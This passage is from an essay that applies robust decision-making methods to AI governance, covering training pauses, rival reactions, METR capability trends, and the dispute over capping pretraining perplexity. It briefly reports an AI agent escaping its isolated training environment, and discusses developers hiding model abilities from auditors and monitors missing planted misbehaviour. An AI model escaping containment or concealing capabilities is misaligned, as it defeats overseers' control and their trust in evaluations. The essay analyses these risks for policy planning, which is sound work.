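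Even the current speed of progress is uncertain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the current pace holds, the next 12 months could bring as much progress as 16 to 36 months at the earlier pace.

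There is little evidence to check AI strategy models against, so a failure that PRIM finds may result from a model's wrong assumptions. Suppose one analyst assumes that safety researchers learn steadily during a pause, while another assumes that they need access to newer AI models to learn anything useful. Long pauses work well in the first analyst's model and achieve nothing in the second's. PRIM could return a box with a density of 1.0 in both cases, because density is the share of model runs in the box that fail, whether or not the model is right.

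Bankes's original defence of exploratory modelling still applies here, since an exploratory model doesn't have to be a validated copy of the real system. Analysts can build several models with conflicting assumptions and run the same strategies through all of them. A condition that leads to failure in every model deserves more attention, while one that does so in only one model reveals a disagreement worth investigating, such as whether safety research needs newer AI models.

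A doubtful model can still be useful, because it can help find a plausible way for a strategy to fail. It is harder to show that there are no other ways, since all the models may share an error, so passing the tests doesn't justify much confidence in a strategy.

### Futures nobody has thought of

Researchers who study decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) distinguish between two kinds of ignorance. In the first, people can list many plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is. In the second, they know only that something they haven't listed may happen. Scenario discovery helps only with the first kind, because it needs a list of futures to work from.

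Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts that transformative new capabilities will appear as models get better at predicting text. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he admits that he does not know what those capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

The literature offers partial answers. Planners can ask participants for surprises and give unlisted possibilities a weight, as described earlier. They can also favour strategies that leave later choices open. This seems to support a pause, since a developer can resume training but can't recall a model that anyone can download. But a pause may also close off choices if a less careful rival takes the lead, so planners still have to judge which options are worth keeping.

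A more practical approach is to start from a consequence without specifying its cause. For example, planners might suppose that developers can no longer tell what their models are doing, and ask what would happen next. This removes the need to foresee the cause, though planners still have to think of the consequence.

If an unforeseen disaster would be just as likely and just as bad under two strategies, leaving it out of the model doesn't change which is better. But if one strategy is more exposed to surprises, leaving them out can make that strategy look better than it is, and this can't be seen from a count of failures. A report that a plan "succeeds in 950 of 1,000 futures" should therefore list what the model leaves out next to that number.

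### Rivals who react to the plan

Analysts can't treat leakage during a pause as an outside factor the way they can treat a drought, which will be equally severe whatever a city builds. Other companies and governments will decide how hard to push after they see who has paused and on what terms.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

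Rivals could respond to a pause by slowing down themselves or by exploiting it, and an analyst who treats leakage as a fixed feature of each future will miss the effect of either response. In the build-or-pause example, pausing failed in 392 of 1,000 futures and building failed in 600. If rivals slow down and leakage falls by three levels, pausing fails in 188. If they exploit the pause and leakage rises by three levels, pausing fails in 596 and loses nearly all of its advantage over building.

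Developers who accept a limit will react to it too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company forbidden to train stronger models can still look for better ways to train them. Its unused discoveries pile up. Someone may leak or steal them, and a company that later breaks the agreement can use them to catch up very quickly. Leakage may therefore grow the longer the limit lasts.

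Analysts can partly account for rivals' reactions by sampling rules of behaviour as well as levels of leakage. In one future the rivals match whatever the first developer does, in another they ignore it, and in a third they speed up whenever it slows down. RAND has experience with this kind of problem because its early combat models always included an enemy.

An intelligent rival will look for the response that does the most damage, and may find one the analysts didn't list. A search algorithm can pick the most damaging listed response in each future, and human players can suggest others. Analysts can go further and use game theory to calculate how rivals will respond, given their goals. Because analysts may not know those goals, they would have to vary them across futures as well.

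### Warnings that come too late

An adaptive strategy works only if the warning comes before the harm and leaves time to act. AI developers may have only months to respond, whereas water agencies usually have years.

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, the growth would be:

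2^(24 ÷ 3.6) = about 100 times

The same formula gives the growth during any delay between taking a measurement and acting on it. The last column uses a slower doubling time for comparison.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
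| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

A government that needs a year to respond would have to set its trigger at a tenth of the level it fears. If it had assumed the slower trend, it would have set the trigger at nearly a third of that level and responded too late.

A hundredfold rise in task length doesn't mean a hundredfold rise in danger. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work. The trend may slow or speed up. Measurement also lags behind the models. METR's older task set was unreliable above 16 hours, and by November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. One evaluation typically takes at least a week or two.

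The process can be slow. In August, Anthropic reported on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is about one doubling time on the software tasks.

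Planners can reduce the problem by changing what happens when no warning arrives. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Under such a rule, development stops if the evidence is missing, whereas with an ordinary signpost it continues until someone detects trouble.

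The drawback is that developers will sometimes stop when they didn't need to. RDM can help people decide whether that is acceptable by testing early and late triggers under different delays and rates of growth. In the Inland Empire results, the water plan that acted on everything at once failed less often than any of the plans that waited.

### The dispute over perplexity

A stop rule still needs something to measure. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called loss:

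log-perplexity = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token

A token is a word or part of a word. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and better models score lower.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own scores. Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that developers' other methods mainly harness that intelligence. If so, a measure of prediction should track progress in general, including abilities that nobody has thought to test, which would make it one of the few signposts for unforeseen developments.

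Others soon raised objections, one of which is fairly easy to fix. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second looks much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test text.

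A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

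Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the most advanced private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because developers under a cap would shift more effort to the later stages.

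Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

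Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. In their extreme example, a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear to be well within the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data. They might also need to retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Sometimes it would be unclear whether a company was cheating, for instance if it had switched to a training method that didn't aim to predict the next token.

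A developer may change its training in response to a limit, whereas a river doesn't change its flow in response to a gauge. The measure can therefore describe progress well for years and stop doing so once decisions depend on it.

None of these critics thinks perplexity is worthless. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple cap, because companies could improve the standard later, though they prefer proposals that also restrict research on training methods. In RDM's terms, their complaint is that a limit on perplexity would have incomplete coverage, because it would miss models that become dangerous through reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate that coverage, since there is no record of dangerous models to count. Adding limits on other measures should raise it, but would also cause more false alarms.

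### Evidence the public can't see

The people who rely on a signpost also have to be able to observe it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

Anthropic's reason may well be sincere. Details that would let everyone check a signpost may also help rivals move faster, which increases leakage. Pachocki had the same worry about publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

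Available evidence also doesn't always show whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as two conditions: the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times uses a somewhat different baseline, but it extends well above and below 2.

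In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If a binding pause had depended on observed progress alone, the parties could still be arguing about whether the pause had begun.

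An outside inspector with full access is probably the best available solution. The inspector can publish a verdict without revealing the secrets behind it, and METR's work comes close to this. The verdict helps people who trust the inspector, but a rival government may not trust the inspector.

### Whether the alternatives do better

Forecasters and experts face many of the same difficulties. A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe also relies on a model of AI development, but keeps it in their head, where nobody else can inspect it. Experts can't give odds for an event that nobody has described. Rivals also react to forecasts, and a confident prediction that one country is about to win the AI race may encourage others to race.

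Forecasts based on trends can also fail suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the scores that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. RDM analysts would not have predicted the change either, but they could have tested whether a plan would survive it if they had considered a wide enough range of rates. A range of half to twice the earlier rate would have missed it.

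Forecasters can take account of things that analysts would struggle to put into an equation, such as a rumour or a change in a company's leadership, and can update their answers in an afternoon. They are also scored on questions that resolve soon, so people can learn which forecasters to trust. This makes forecasting the better choice for a government that wants to know whether a rival will release a stronger model this quarter. RDM is more useful when the government has a plan that must last several years and wants to know what would make it fail.

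### What remains without a trusted model

If nobody trusts a model of AI development, analysts should stop reporting the share of futures in which a plan fails, the coverage and density of a box, and the crossing probabilities calculated from them. They can still do what RAND did before it had scenario discovery, which was to list the plan's load-bearing assumptions, suppose that each one fails, and agree on responses in advance.

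Here is how that might look for a limit on perplexity. The assumptions come from the dispute above, and the responses are illustrations.

| Load-bearing assumption | Sign that it is failing | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity tracks the abilities that matter | Models with similar perplexity get very different test results | Add a limit based on those tests |
| Auditors can detect gaming | Brief retraining reveals hidden abilities | Treat the model as over the limit |
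| Unused discoveries stay secret | A theft, or a rival suddenly using the same methods | Restrict research on training methods too |
| People can still monitor what models do | Monitors miss misbehaviour that testers planted | Stop training stronger models until a better monitor exists |
| All the leading developers take part | One of them refuses an audit | Ask governments to enforce the limit |

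OpenAI's models already show the first sign, since GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but different capabilities. An analyst can find that weakness with a list and two test scores, without a simulation.

For a stress test, the parties suppose that one assumption has failed and work through what each of them would do that week. They should also test the assumptions in pairs, because an agreement may survive one failure but not two. Five assumptions make ten pairs, which a group could cover in a couple of days. Larger combinations quickly become too many to discuss, and the lack of a computer search will be a disadvantage there.

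The responses need as much detail as the signposts. An agreement has to specify who takes the measurement, how soon the parties must act, and what happens if a company withholds the evidence. Treating withheld evidence as a crossed limit would give companies a reason to let inspectors in. Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.
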